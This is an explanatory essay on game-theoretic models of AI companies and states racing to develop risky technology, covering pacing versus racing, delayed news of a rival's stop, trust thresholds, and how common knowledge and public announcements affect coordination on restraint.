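Faster safety progress favors pacing because it narrows the difference between pacing and racing. If g is close to 1, a firm that paces gives up very little growth. With the example's profits and a constant hazard of 0.9, racing is the only equilibrium when g is below 0.1, and both racing and pacing are equilibria when g is between 0.1 and 0.55. Above 0.55, racing from every position is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety progress also makes racing more attractive by making it less dangerous, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that the first effect is at least as strong if the hazard rises no faster than in proportion to distance. They also find that racing can remain an equilibrium even as g approaches 1 if the hazard starts at zero and rises in a straight line.

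Patience matters because the worst danger in a race comes late, when the firms are far above the threshold, and a patient firm gives those later dangers more weight. (If the hazard were constant, patience would not move the cutoffs.)

A different kind of safety progress has the opposite effect. Suppose researchers left the threshold unchanged but halved the danger of exceeding it, from a constant 0.9 to 0.45. The new danger is below the lower cutoff of 0.5, so firms that could have paced indefinitely at no risk would race, and face a 36% chance of disaster in each unit of time. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find a similar reversal in a race between two states to deploy a dangerous technology. In one of their examples, where the states are only mildly hostile, both leader and laggard hold back if deploying the most powerful version they can build carries more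 than about a 20% chance of disaster. Below about 17%, both deploy it. Reducing that chance from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall risk.

### The threat of racing, and models that rivals cannot see

Under the pacing strategies described so far, firms ignore the past. Fudenberg and Koh also let firms punish a breach with the grim trigger. They allow a wide class of profit functions and assume that the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. Permanent pacing is then sustainable if and only if each firm prefers joint pacing to joint racing at every point along the way.

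At such hazards the threat is credible for the same reason as in the repeated dilemma, and no threat could be more severe, because a firm can always secure its racing payoff. In the repeated dilemma, a player who cheated received T for at least one round before anyone responded. Here the rival responds instantly, so a firm that cheats gets only the payoff from joint racing, and firms no longer need to be patient enough to forgo a first-round gain. With the profits of the main example, though, the condition is exactly the lower cutoff, so punishment does not extend permanent pacing to lower risks. Punishment also depends on firms being able to resume development, which they cannot do in *Racing to Ruin* once they have stopped.

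In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) use the same threat to support a bargain in which a technology leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up the dangerous line of research. Money would not work in place of knowledge, because a leader far enough ahead would stop paying. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard able to race again, which holds the leader to the bargain even when neither can monitor the other perfectly. When the rewards of winning are high, the bargain is possible only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large.

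Instant response is a strong assumption for AI, since companies use their newest models internally before anyone outside sees them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* therefore includes a second version of its game, in which an AI model earns profit, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after a deployment lag L. A firm that secretly races for that long builds a lead of (1 − g)L. Once the rival finds out, it races too, but it cannot close the gap, and the cheat earns higher profits until disaster strikes.

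How long a lag can pacing survive? With the example's parameters and a constant hazard of 0.9, the paper's formula for the value of cheating becomes

B(L) = 0.4167 − 0.0718 exp(−2.4L).

With no lag, cheating is worth 0.345, the same as joint racing. If the rival never found out, it would be worth 0.417. Pacing is worth 0.4, which equals the value of cheating at L ≈ 0.61, so pacing is an equilibrium only up to that lag. This limit is calculated from the formula and does not appear in the paper. The same calculation for other constant hazards shows that the limit is very sensitive to the risk.

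| Constant hazard | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1.00 or more | No limit |

These units have no fixed length in months. Two racing firms would double their profits in 0.69 units, so at a hazard of 0.9 the rival has to find out in a little less than one doubling time. But the firms in the example are extremely impatient, and value a profit one doubling time away at an eighth of the same profit now. If r were 1.5 instead of 3, the longest lag would be 1.41 units, or about two doubling times. Firms have to learn what their rivals are doing sooner when the perceived risk is lower, and the direction of this effect is more reliable than any of the numbers.

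Pacing is not assured even where the lag has no limit. The version with hidden models uses a weaker equilibrium test, which requires only that neither firm can gain by changing its own plan while its rival's stays the same. Joint racing passes this test at every level of risk, because if one of two tied firms slows down, the other still sets the frontier, so the first loses profit without making anyone safer.

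### Relaxing the assumptions

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs competing for a prize that favors the first to arrive. Each lab decides once how much of its computing power to put into making its models more capable. In Gan's main scenario, racing labs get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A common rule chosen to serve all three labs would lengthen the transition to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow part of the way, and most of the benefit is lost.

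This is discouraging for a company that means to lead by example. It has much less bearing on conditional promises, because Gan's labs cannot speed up again when a rival breaks its word, so they cannot threaten to. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a summary of the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, reports a more hopeful result for a single firm. If one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. Gan's labs also slow down when a rival does, so the models differ mostly in how much labs slow down. Gan finds that this depends on how the prize is shared.

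Adding a prize for winning weakens the argument more than adding a third firm does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lead raises profits but never allows breakout. If a lead of 0.2 were enough for breakout, a firm could build that lead secretly in 0.4 units of time at g = ½, so pacing could fail well before the lag reached 0.61.

In the model, the firms also know the hazard and can see where the threshold lies. In reality they would disagree about both, and one firm that thought the risk low would be enough to start a race, as in the one-round game. Nobody can directly measure the distance above the threshold, so two firms that agreed on the danger might still break an agreement by accident if each believed it was keeping pace with safety but measured safety differently.

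Finally, safety advances at the same speed whether the firms race or pause. A slowdown would reduce g and make pacing harder to sustain if safety researchers need the newest models to study, but it would raise g if it freed computing power for safety work. Gan models this shift of computing power to safety with diminishing returns. Raising safety's share from 5% to 25% speeds up learning by only about 60% and cuts the risk for racing labs from 75% to 53.6%, far less than slowing down does. Some safety progress is still necessary, because a delay in which researchers learned nothing would only prolong exposure to systems that were already dangerous.

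### Knowing how strong a rival is

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, openness helps because a firm gains less by cheating when its progress becomes visible sooner. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that rivals take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) shows that openness can have either effect. In its model, two states each choose once how much performance to give up for safety, and the better performer is more likely to win. When the states learn each other's capabilities, they take fewer risks if they are far apart and more if they are close.

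Which effect is larger depends on how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge as long as a performance lead of 0.1 gives less than about a 65% chance of winning, on a scale where full safety lowers performance by 1. Above that threshold, public knowledge is more dangerous. They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted of Soviet missile production without proof, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The example fits the model imperfectly, since the Americans were misled rather than merely uninformed.

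A race can be safer when the rivals are level than when one is behind. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, both states always know their relative positions, and the laggard can cause a disaster itself by deploying something it does not yet understand. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard has a fair chance of winning with inferior technology, it takes that risk. Once it has caught up, it can get the same performance more safely, so the overall risk falls. If hostility is moderate or the laggard is weak, it holds off deploying while behind, and the risk rises when it draws level. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower can race to catch up without adding any danger, because only the frontier is dangerous. Their case for letting a rival draw level is therefore weaker if laggards can cause disasters too.

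These results concern two kinds of information. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states learn how strong a rival is, but they choose only once, so they cannot use this knowledge to punish a breach. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival has sped up and can respond. A company that publishes its capabilities reveals both its strength and whether it has sped up. In a close and decisive race, confirmation that a rival had kept to an agreed pace might support restraint better than a full account of what its latest model could do.

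## Models in which a rival's stop is seen late or its motives are in doubt

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that slows down can speed up again if its rival cheats. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (published in July 2026 and revised in August), instead models two firms that develop at full speed until they decide to stop. A firm that has stopped cannot restart, because rebuilding its teams and infrastructure would cost too much. This makes stopping much riskier than slowing down, so a firm's decision depends more on what it knows about its rival.

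Profits and disasters work much as they do in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, except that there is no safety threshold and the danger lasts only while someone is still advancing the technology. If both firms stop in time, the danger disappears and they keep earning what they earn now. If only one stops, the danger remains, and the other's progress reduces the profits of the firm that stopped.

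### Stopping in full view

Suppose that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. A firm whose rival has stopped can stop too or continue alone. Continuing for another moment raises all its future profits by a small percentage but risks losing them all, so it continues as long as its profit growth rate exceeds the hazard rate. Its discount rate does not matter, because the gain and the loss apply to the same future profits. The ceiling is the point at which the hazard rate reaches the profit growth rate for two firms that are level.

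At the ceiling, a firm can safely stop first because its rival will see the stop and prefer to stop too rather than continue alone. Each firm knows this about the other, so the technology doesn't advance past the ceiling in any equilibrium. The argument extends to more firms, but it requires a longer chain of reasoning. The first firm to stop must expect the second to stop, and must also expect the second to count on the third. Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume common knowledge of rationality, which means that all the firms are rational, all know it, all know that the others know it, and so on.

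Below the ceiling, stopping first is costly, because the remaining firm still gains by pressing on. The two cannot stop together there either, since each would do better by continuing once the other had stopped. In equilibrium, therefore, both stop at the ceiling, or one stops early and the other somewhat later, still below the ceiling. The technology always gets at least as far as a monopolist would take it. (A monopolist here is a firm whose rival never got started.)

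One of the paper's examples shows how far apart these points can be. Two firms compete for shares of a growing market. When they are level, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.8, of which 0.3 comes from market growth and 0.5 from customers taken from the rival. The hazard starts at 0.2 and rises exponentially at a rate of 0.4. The first row and the disaster probabilities below are not in the paper but follow from its formulas.

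| Where development stops | Technology level | Hazard at that point | Chance of disaster on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best common stopping point for the two firms | 1.01 | 0.30 | 22% |
| Monopolist's choice | 1.91 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Ceiling | 3.47 | 0.80 | 78% |

In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute for this case, both firms stop at the ceiling. Both would be better off stopping at 1.01, because the customers they take from each other cancel out, but neither can make the other stop there. They therefore face a 78% chance of disaster even with perfect information and perfect rationality. They accept this much danger partly because they stand to lose only their profits. A company whose own progress raised its profit at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year would keep going until the hazard reached 0.5 a year, a 39% annual chance of disaster.

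### When news of a stop is slow

AI companies cannot see each other stop, so in the next version of the model, news of a stop reaches the rival at a rate ω, with an average delay of 1/ω. A firm that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still racing. A firm that stops first loses ground and remains in danger until its rival hears the news.

To isolate the effect of delay, Fudenberg and Koh use the same kind of profits as in their pacing model, where a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. The hazard is a constant λ, larger than α, which puts the firms at the ceiling from the start: each would stop immediately if it knew that the other had. In the paper's example, r (the discount rate) is 0.1, λ is 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25. With a hazard of 1, a race lasts one unit of time on average before disaster strikes. (These numbers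 break the paper's own condition that r exceed α − β, but the payoffs are still finite because λ exceeds α.)

The table shows the value of each course of action per unit of current profit when ω = 0.5, which means an average delay of two units of time.

| What happens | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | 1/r | 10.00 |
| The rival has stopped; the firm races until it hears, then stops | (r + ω) / [r(ω + r + λ − α)] | 5.45 |
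| The firm stops first; the rival races until it hears, then stops | (r + ω) / [r(ω + r + λ + β)] | 3.24 |
| Both race forever | 1 / (r + λ − α + β) | 1.18 |
| The firm stops; the rival races forever | 1 / (r + λ + β) | 0.74 |

A firm that expects its rival to race until it hears of a stop has to compare 3.24 with 1.18, so at this rate it should stop first. The slower the news, the less stopping first is worth, and the two values are equal when

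ω = rα / (λ − α + β) = 1/15.

Below this critical rate, racing forever is an equilibrium. Each firm races because the other does, although disaster is then certain and both would be far better off stopping. Stopping at once is also an equilibrium, because each firm would stop if it expected the other to.

At a rate of 1/15, the average delay is fifteen units and the average race lasts only one, so the news has a 1 in 16 chance of arriving before the disaster. Stopping first is worthwhile even at those odds because the alternative is so bad. Faster profit growth and greater impatience raise the critical rate, while a higher hazard lowers it. A larger β also lowers it, because a firm that stops first suffers from its rival's progress only until the news arrives, whereas in an endless race it suffers for as long as the race lasts.

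Above the critical rate, no equilibrium in this example has both firms racing forever. But each would rather stop second, which is worth 5.45, than first, which is worth 3.24. The result is a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in and both lose by waiting. Faster news reduces the gain from holding out. At ω = 10, stopping second is worth 9.53 and stopping first 8.90, while each unit of joint delay lowers payoffs by about 7.5, so neither firm has reason to wait long. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when news is fast enough, the firms' average overshoot of the ceiling is at most proportional to the average delay.

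However, "fast enough" is a demanding condition. With the example's numbers, the bound applies only when ω is above about 18, which is about 275 times the critical rate. Between the two rates, the theory guarantees that the race will end, but not that it will end soon. At a hazard of 1, a delay of one time unit carries a 63% chance of disaster.

### When a rival may never stop

So far, each firm has been sure that its rival would stop on hearing the news. Now suppose it assigns only probability q to this, and probability 1 − q to the rival being a type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh call this type "crazy", but it could also be a rational company that puts the hazard below 0.5. Its profit growth would exceed its estimate of the hazard, so it would keep racing whatever its rival did.

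The firms can coordinate in two ways. One firm can stop first and hope that the other follows. At ω = 0.5, this is worth 3.24 if the rival is rational and 0.74 if it is not, compared with 1.18 for racing forever, so it pays when

q ≥ (1.18 − 0.74) / (3.24 − 0.74) ≈ 17%,

or odds of about 0.21 that the rival is rational.

Alternatively, both can stop on an agreed date. Stopping on that date is worth 10 (R) if the rival also stops then and 0.74 (S) if the rival never stops. Continuing to race until news arrives that the rival has stopped is worth 5.45 (T) against a rational rival and 1.18 (P) against one that never stops. These payoffs form an assurance game, and the formula for required confidence in the one-round game applies unchanged. Stopping on the date requires about 9% confidence, or odds of 0.096, that the rival will do the same.

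| Chance that the rival is rational | What can happen at ω = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Every equilibrium is an endless race |
| 9% to 17% | Rational firms may stop together or race forever |
| Above 17% | Rational firms may stop together, and an endless race is no longer an equilibrium |

Even when each firm thinks its rival more than 17% likely to be rational, some equilibria leave a small chance that two rational firms race forever, because each may hold out in the hope that the other will stop. That chance is at most the square of the threshold odds divided by the actual odds. If each firm thinks its rival 50% likely to be rational, the actual odds are 1, the threshold odds are 0.21, and the chance is at most 0.21², or about 4%.

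Between 9% and 17%, neither firm will stop first, but both would stop on a given date if each expected the other to. An announcement could set that date without changing either firm's payoffs or its opinion of its rival. The date can be in the future, since neither firm learns anything about the other before then. But if the firms agree to stop one unit of time from now, they have a 63% chance of disaster before that date.

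### Why so little trust is enough

In this example, a firm will stop for good even if it thinks its rival is only 9% likely to do the same, because it has little to lose by stopping. Endless racing would ruin it anyway. Against a rival that never stops, it gets 1.18 by racing and 0.74 by stopping, so it loses only 0.44 if it wrongly trusts its rival, compared with the 10 it gets if both stop.

If the hazard is lower, the firm has more to lose. The paper's formulas give these thresholds when the other parameters stay the same and ω is 0.5.

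| Hazard λ | Critical news rate | Chance needed for a joint stop | Chance needed to rule out an endless race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.067 | 9% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 0.091 | 17% | 24% |
| 0.6 | 0.143 | 45% | 38% |

At a hazard of 0.6, a firm that keeps racing after its rival stops loses little by waiting for confirmation, so an agreement to stop on a set date is harder to sustain than a stop by one firm that the other follows. Below a hazard of 0.5, neither firm wants to stop even if the other already has. Impatience (a higher r) also raises the thresholds. With the hazard back at 1 but r at 0.5 instead of 0.1, the threshold is 26% for a joint stop and 72% for ruling out an endless race.

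Disaster can remain likely even when the threshold is low. A rational firm that stops at the 9% threshold thinks there is a 91% chance that its rival will race until disaster. Even if each of the two firms has an independent 50% chance of being rational, there is a 75% chance that at least one never stops, in which case disaster is certain. The guarantees in the high-trust zone apply only when both firms are in fact rational.

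### How faster news can do harm

In the model, whether quicker news of a rival's stop helps depends on what the firms think of each other. Quicker news makes stopping first more attractive, because the rival responds sooner, but it also means a firm loses less by ignoring an agreed date and waiting for confirmation. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with odds of 0.09 that the rival is rational, a probability of about 8%.

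| News rate ω | Average delay | What can happen at odds of 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.43 | More than 2.3 | Rational firms may stop together or race forever |
| 0.43 to 1.79 | 0.56 to 2.3 | Every equilibrium is an endless race |
| Above 1.79 | Less than 0.56 | Stopping first pays, and an endless race is no longer an equilibrium |

When news is slow, a firm that waits for confirmation spends a long time in danger, so it might as well stop on the agreed date. As ω rises from 0.43 to 1.79, the value of waiting while a rival has stopped rises from about 5.1 to 7.9, which is enough to make the joint stop fail. The value of stopping first doubles over the same range, from about 3.0 to 6.0, but a firm that thinks its rival is only 8% likely to respond needs the full increase before it will take the risk. Cutting the average monitoring delay from three units to one would therefore make ruin certain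 where a joint stop had been possible, and only a further cut, to about half a unit, would avert it.

This effect should only slightly worry people who want AI companies to be more open, because it is limited to a narrow range of beliefs. With the paper's parameters, it occurs only if each firm thinks its rival is between about 7% and 12% likely to be rational. Faster news never moves more confident firms into the zone of certain ruin if they did not start there. Less confident firms could not have stopped together even before news sped up, and below about 5%, no speed of news is enough for them to do so. When the hazard is 0.6, the range shifts to between about 35% and 42%, which is still narrow.

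The harm also depends on stops being permanent. A firm that stops as promised and then learns that its rival is still racing cannot respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and *Agreements Have a Clock*, the other side can respond to a breach, so faster detection makes restraint easier to sustain. Companies making a real agreement may therefore need to settle in advance what happens if one of them misses the date, since better monitoring alone could encourage each to wait for the other.

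### Talk, slowdowns and other firms

The firms in *Racing to Ruin* never communicate, so the model cannot directly show the effect of repeated announcements, but it does show what they would have to achieve. At ω = 0.5, two firms that each think the other is 12% likely to be rational need only a date. If each put that likelihood at 5%, they would ignore any date, and an announcement would help only if it made each firm more confident that the other was willing to stop.

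Silence can also lower a firm's confidence that its rival will stop. If a rational rival would probably have stopped by now, the longer the firm hears nothing, the more its rival looks like the type that never stops. A firm that is merely holding out in a war of attrition therefore damages its own reputation. Repeating a promise to stop might limit the damage, if the rival had some reason to believe it.

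In the model, a firm can only continue at full speed or stop permanently. It cannot slow down a little, see whether its rival follows, and then slow down more, which would put less at risk than stopping for good. But because a stop is permanent, a rival that learns of one knows the firm will not restart. A real company that paused could resume the following week, so its rivals would learn less from the pause. Fudenberg and Koh noted in the July version that if firms could restart, the threat of restarting might support stops well below the ceiling, but might also keep a race going beyond it.

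As in the one-round game, assurance is harder with more rivals. With four independent rivals and roughly the same payoffs, a company would need to think each of them about 54% likely to be rational before it could be 9% confident that all four are. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the firms put more of it into speed and less into safety.

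The hazard may instead grow with the number of active firms. In that case, each firm that stops makes the race safer for those that remain, which encourages them to continue, and the ceiling depends on the hazard that a single remaining firm would create. In the market-share example, the ceiling would rise from 3.47 to about 5.2 if one firm alone created half the hazard of two.

It matters even more whether the danger ends when development stops. If a system remains as dangerous after its makers stop improving it, stopping only prevents the hazard from growing. Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm then compares its profit growth with λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard is rising. In the market-share example, this ratio never exceeds 0.4, while profit grows at 0.8 for two firms that are level, so the ceiling disappears. A high but steady hazard gives the firms no reason to stop,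 because they would already have so little future left to protect that further risk would hardly matter to them.

Both firms in the model agree on the hazard. If they did not, an agreement could fail even when both thought the danger large enough to justify stopping. At ω = 0.5, a company that put the hazard at 1 would stop on the agreed date if it were at least 9% confident in its rival. A rival that put the hazard at 0.6 would need to be at least 45% confident. If it were only 30% confident, it would not stop, although it would have stopped alongside a company it trusted more. The more worried company therefore has to consider how much its rival trusts it, as well as how dangerous its rival thinks the race is.

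## Common knowledge: what it adds to knowing, and what public statements do

Suppose that two companies, Alder and Birch, are in the one-round race with a prize of 1 and a disaster worth −9. Each has privately found that there is a 20% chance the winner would lose control. At that risk, each should hold back if it is at least 44% confident that the other will. But most of the industry thinks the risk is only 5%, and a company that believes this races whatever its rival does. Alder and Birch each think there is a 30% chance that the other has discovered the true figure. Because 30% is below 44%, both race, and each has an expected payoff of −1.80, although each would get 0 if both held back.

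Now a consultant tells Alder, in confidence, that Birch has the same findings. Alder still races because Birch, still only 30% confident in Alder, is going to race. The consultant then tells Birch about Alder, also in confidence. Each company now knows that the other knows the danger, but neither knows about the other's briefing, so each still expects the other to race. Further confidential briefings would tell each company more about what the other knows, but there would always be another level of knowledge missing. If the consultant had told both companies everything in the same room, no level would be missing.

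A fact is mutual knowledge in a group when everyone knows it. It is common knowledge when everyone also knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that too, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each know that their instructor will be late but think that nobody else knows. When one of them says it aloud, the fact they each already knew becomes common knowledge.

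### Two definitions

An endless chain of "knows that" seems more than any mind could hold. The philosopher David Lewis, in the book *Convention* (1969), got around this by defining common knowledge through a public basis, such as an announcement that everyone hears. On this account, a fact is common knowledge in a group if some state of affairs meets three conditions:

- Everyone has reason to believe that the state of affairs holds.
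- It indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe that it holds.
- It indicates the fact to everyone.

One thing indicates another to a person if having reason to believe the first would give that person reason to believe the second. Lewis also assumed that the members of the group share the same rationality, background information and standards for drawing conclusions, and know this. Together, these assumptions produce the chain. Alder can infer from the announcement both the fact and that Birch heard the announcement. Since Birch reasons as Alder does, Birch can also infer the fact, and can infer that Alder can. Nobody has to think through all the levels, because Lewis required only reasons to believe, which people may never use. Lewis later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate, since what everyone has reason to believe in this way may be false.

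*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) defines common knowledge mathematically. For each person, the definition groups together the possible states of the world that the person cannot tell apart. A path starts at the true state, and each step moves to a state that some person, not necessarily the same one each time, cannot tell apart from the current one. An event is common knowledge if it happens in every state that such a path can reach. If even one path, however long, leads to a state where the event does not happen, the event is not common knowledge.

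### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, used such a path to show that even a very large amount of shared knowledge can be too little. The following version keeps the game's structure but uses the payoffs of the AI race. The risk of losing control is either 5% or 12%, each equally likely beforehand. At 5%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 12%, it is an assurance game in which a company should hold back if it is at least 81% confident that its rival will.

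Only Alder learns the true risk. If it is 12%, Alder's computer automatically sends a message to Birch's computer, which automatically confirms it. Alder's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost, which happens to 1% of them. Each company then sees how many messages its own computer has sent and makes its choice.

1. If the risk is 5%, Alder races, because racing is better whatever Birch does.
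2. Suppose Birch has received nothing. Either the risk is 5%, or it is 12% and Alder's message went missing. The odds are 100 to 1 in favor of 5%, so Birch races.
3. Suppose Alder has sent its message and received no confirmation. Its own message may have gone missing (a 1% chance), or it may have arrived and the confirmation gone missing (a 0.99% chance). If its own message went missing, Birch has received nothing and races. Alder can therefore be at most 49.7% confident that Birch will hold back. It needs 81%, so it races.
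4. Suppose Birch has received the message, confirmed it and heard nothing more. It is slightly more likely than not that the confirmation went missing, which would leave Alder without a confirmation and racing. Birch races too.

The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. On average, 99 arrive before one is lost, so the companies usually know that the risk is 12%, know that they know it, and so on through dozens of levels, and they race anyway. A more reliable channel would not help, because even if only one message in a million were lost, a company waiting for a reply would still think its own last message slightly more likely to have been lost than delivered. In Aumann's terms, a path of undelivered messages always leads back to the state in which the risk is 5%.

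Restraint fails here because the companies expect confirmations. If Alder could send one message and Birch could not reply, Alder would be 99% confident that Birch had received it, and holding back would be an equilibrium. When a company expects a reply and none arrives, it becomes less confident that its message was received. The result also depends on the payoffs. If the higher risk were 20% instead of 12%, the required confidence would be 44%, and Alder could hold back without a confirmation. Birch, knowing this, could hold back as soon as one message arrived.

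### What this means for private reassurance

When two chief executives meet and promise each other to hold back, the promise becomes common knowledge between them. As Aumann noted, an event is common knowledge between two people if both are present and see each other there. Rivals are closer to the electronic mail game when they rely on intermediaries, or when each is unsure that the message has reached the people who decide. The danger is greatest when restraint requires high confidence, as it does when the perceived risk is moderate, because a company then treats every missing answer as a reason to race.

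*Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's result to groups of more than two players who hold open meetings but never all meet together. Five AI companies could therefore hold many sincere meetings in groups of two or three and still fail to coordinate.

A mediator who informs everyone in the same way can do better. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator messages both players instead of telling one and leaving that player to tell the other. If 1% of the mediator's messages go missing, independently of each other, a company that has received one is 99% confident that its rival has too. That exceeds the 81% it needs, without any confirmations. An inspector or a government agency could be the mediator for AI companies, provided that every company expected it to inform all of them.

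### Public events

A public announcement can change what people do even when it tells them only what they already know. In a puzzle retold by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two of the guests at a barbecue have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not their own, so both know that at least one guest is messy. The cook announces this and rings a bell repeatedly, asking anyone who is messy to wipe their face. At the first ring nobody moves. Each messy guest then reasons that the other would have moved if everyone else had looked clean, so at the second ring both wipe their faces. Without the announcement, neither would have moved, however many times the bell rang. Ten messy guests would all move at the tenth ring. The repetition matters because each ring gives the guests a chance to act, and everyone sees whether anyone does.

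The political scientist Michael Chwe built a theory on this effect in *Rational Ritual* (2001), which argues that ceremonies and mass broadcasts help people coordinate because participants can see others taking part. Chwe had already looked for the effect in advertising. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) reports that advertisements during the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season, cost exceptionally much per viewer. Chwe's explanation was that viewers know everyone else is watching. This should matter most for products that people prefer to buy when others buy them too, such as Apple's Macintosh computer or beer, and least for products such as batteries. Sellers of the more social products were indeed the ones who paid extra for large audiences. The evidence is indirect, since these companies may want large audiences for other reasons, and buying a consumer product is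 a very different decision from giving up a lead in AI.

Morris and Shin measure the effect of publicity in a model in which two investors profit only if both invest. They compare the effect of public news on an investor's behavior with the effect it would have if it mattered only as information about the investment. In one case calculated from their formula, where public and private information are equally poor, the public news has about twice the effect. The difference arises because each investor also uses the news to judge what the other is likely to think.

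Discouraging news also has more effect when it is public. When Amodei told the audience in Davos that he could not just slow down, his rivals heard it, and each could assume the others had too. A competitor who says publicly and often that nobody can stop the race makes restraint harder for companies that would prefer it, including those that don't believe the claim but expect others to.

### When nearly certain is enough

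Coordination would hardly ever happen if it required literal common knowledge, since someone may always have missed the broadcast. *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) replaces knowledge with a level of confidence, p (p here no longer means the risk of losing control). An event is common p-belief if everyone thinks it at least p likely, everyone thinks it at least p likely that everyone thinks so, and so on without end.

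Common p-belief also has a shortcut through public events. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone thinks it at least p likely that it has happened. *Common p-Belief* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) restates the theorem that a fact is common p-belief exactly when some p-evident event has happened that would lead everyone to think the fact at least p likely. For example, whenever both of the mediator's messages arrive, each company is 99% sure that both have, so their arrival is 0.99-evident and what they report is common 0.99-belief. With five companies, a company that has received its message would be only about 96% sure that the other four have too.

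The p in this definition can be set to the confidence required in the one-round game. Morris and Shin show that if each player should hold back when at least p confident that the others will, there is an equilibrium in which they all hold back whenever the payoffs are common p-belief. In the AI race with a 12% risk of losing control, common 0.82-belief is enough. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, the required confidence is 1/9, so common 0.12-belief is enough.

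The electronic mail game fails this test even when players have dozens of levels of knowledge, because the higher risk never becomes common p-belief for any p of one half or more, however many messages arrive. Being fairly confident at every level can therefore be more useful than being certain at many. This favors a plain announcement that nearly everyone hears over a long private correspondence.

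### Slight doubts about the stakes

So far, the companies have agreed on the numbers but been unsure what their rivals know. In practice, each would make its own estimate of the risk. Suppose their estimates never differ by more than one percentage point, and Alder's is 14%. With D = 9W, the race is an assurance game above 10%, and Alder knows that Birch's estimate is at least 13%. But if Birch's estimate were 13%, Birch would have to allow that Alder's might be 12%, and if Alder's were 12%, Alder would have to allow that Birch's might be 11%. Two more steps lead to a company with an estimate of 9%, which would race whatever its rival did. So although both companies know that they are in an assurance game, this is not common knowledge.

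van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, proved how much this can matter. A global game is one in which each player privately observes the payoffs with a small error. In their example, two people decide whether to invest. Investing pays θ if both do it and θ − 1 if only one does, and not investing pays 0. If θ were common knowledge and lay between 0 and 1, there would be two equilibria, one in which both invest and one in which neither does. With private errors there is only one, in which each invests if their own estimate of θ is above one half, and this remains true however small the errors are.

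Applied to the AI race, the argument begins just above 10%, where a company needs to be almost certain that its rival will hold back. The rival's estimate is about as likely to be lower as higher, and a rival below 10% races, so the company can be only about 50% confident, and it races. A company with a slightly higher estimate then faces a rival who, about half the time, is in the range where companies race, so it races as well. The argument continues upward until 50% confidence is enough. In the formula for required confidence, this happens at

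p = 2W / (2W + D),

where p is again the risk of losing control. With D = 9W, that is about 18%. Companies that put the risk between 10% and 18% would therefore race, although mutual restraint would be an equilibrium if the risk were common knowledge.

The general result is that, as the errors shrink, players in a two-person game with two equilibria end up in the risk-dominant one. The risk-dominant choice is roughly the best reply to a rival who is equally likely to make either choice (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides). In a symmetric race, holding back is risk-dominant if the required confidence is below 50%, which means that R − T is larger than P − S, and this is true of some races but not others.

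| Race | Required confidence | Risk-dominant choice |
|---|---|---|
| One round, 12% risk, D = 9W | 81% | Race |
| One round, 20% risk, D = 9W | 44% | Hold back |
| Payoffs of Katzke and Futerman | 11% | Hold back |
| Abraham and colleagues, gain 2 and shared cost 3 | 67% | Race |
| Repeated dilemma with grim trigger, discount factor 0.9 | 6% | Hold back |

In Abraham and colleagues' game, holding back is risk-dominant only if the shared loss from accelerating is more than twice the gain. That threshold is well above the point at which they say cooperation becomes viable.

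Passing the test does not guarantee restraint in the one-round AI race. In the investment example, someone with a high enough estimate invests no matter what the other does, which starts a matching chain of reasoning from the top down. That chain cannot start in the one-round race, because a company that is certain its rival will race always does better by racing. Private doubts therefore rule out restraint between 10% and 18%, but above 18% both restraint and racing remain possible. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a large enough harm makes a state hold back even against a racing rival, so the chain can start from the top.

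More competitors make the test harder to pass. For games with many similar players, Morris and Shin's rule is to act as though every possible number of others holding back were equally likely. If four rivals must all hold back to avert the danger, the rule puts the chance that they do at one in five, so restraint passes the test only if the required confidence is at most 20%.

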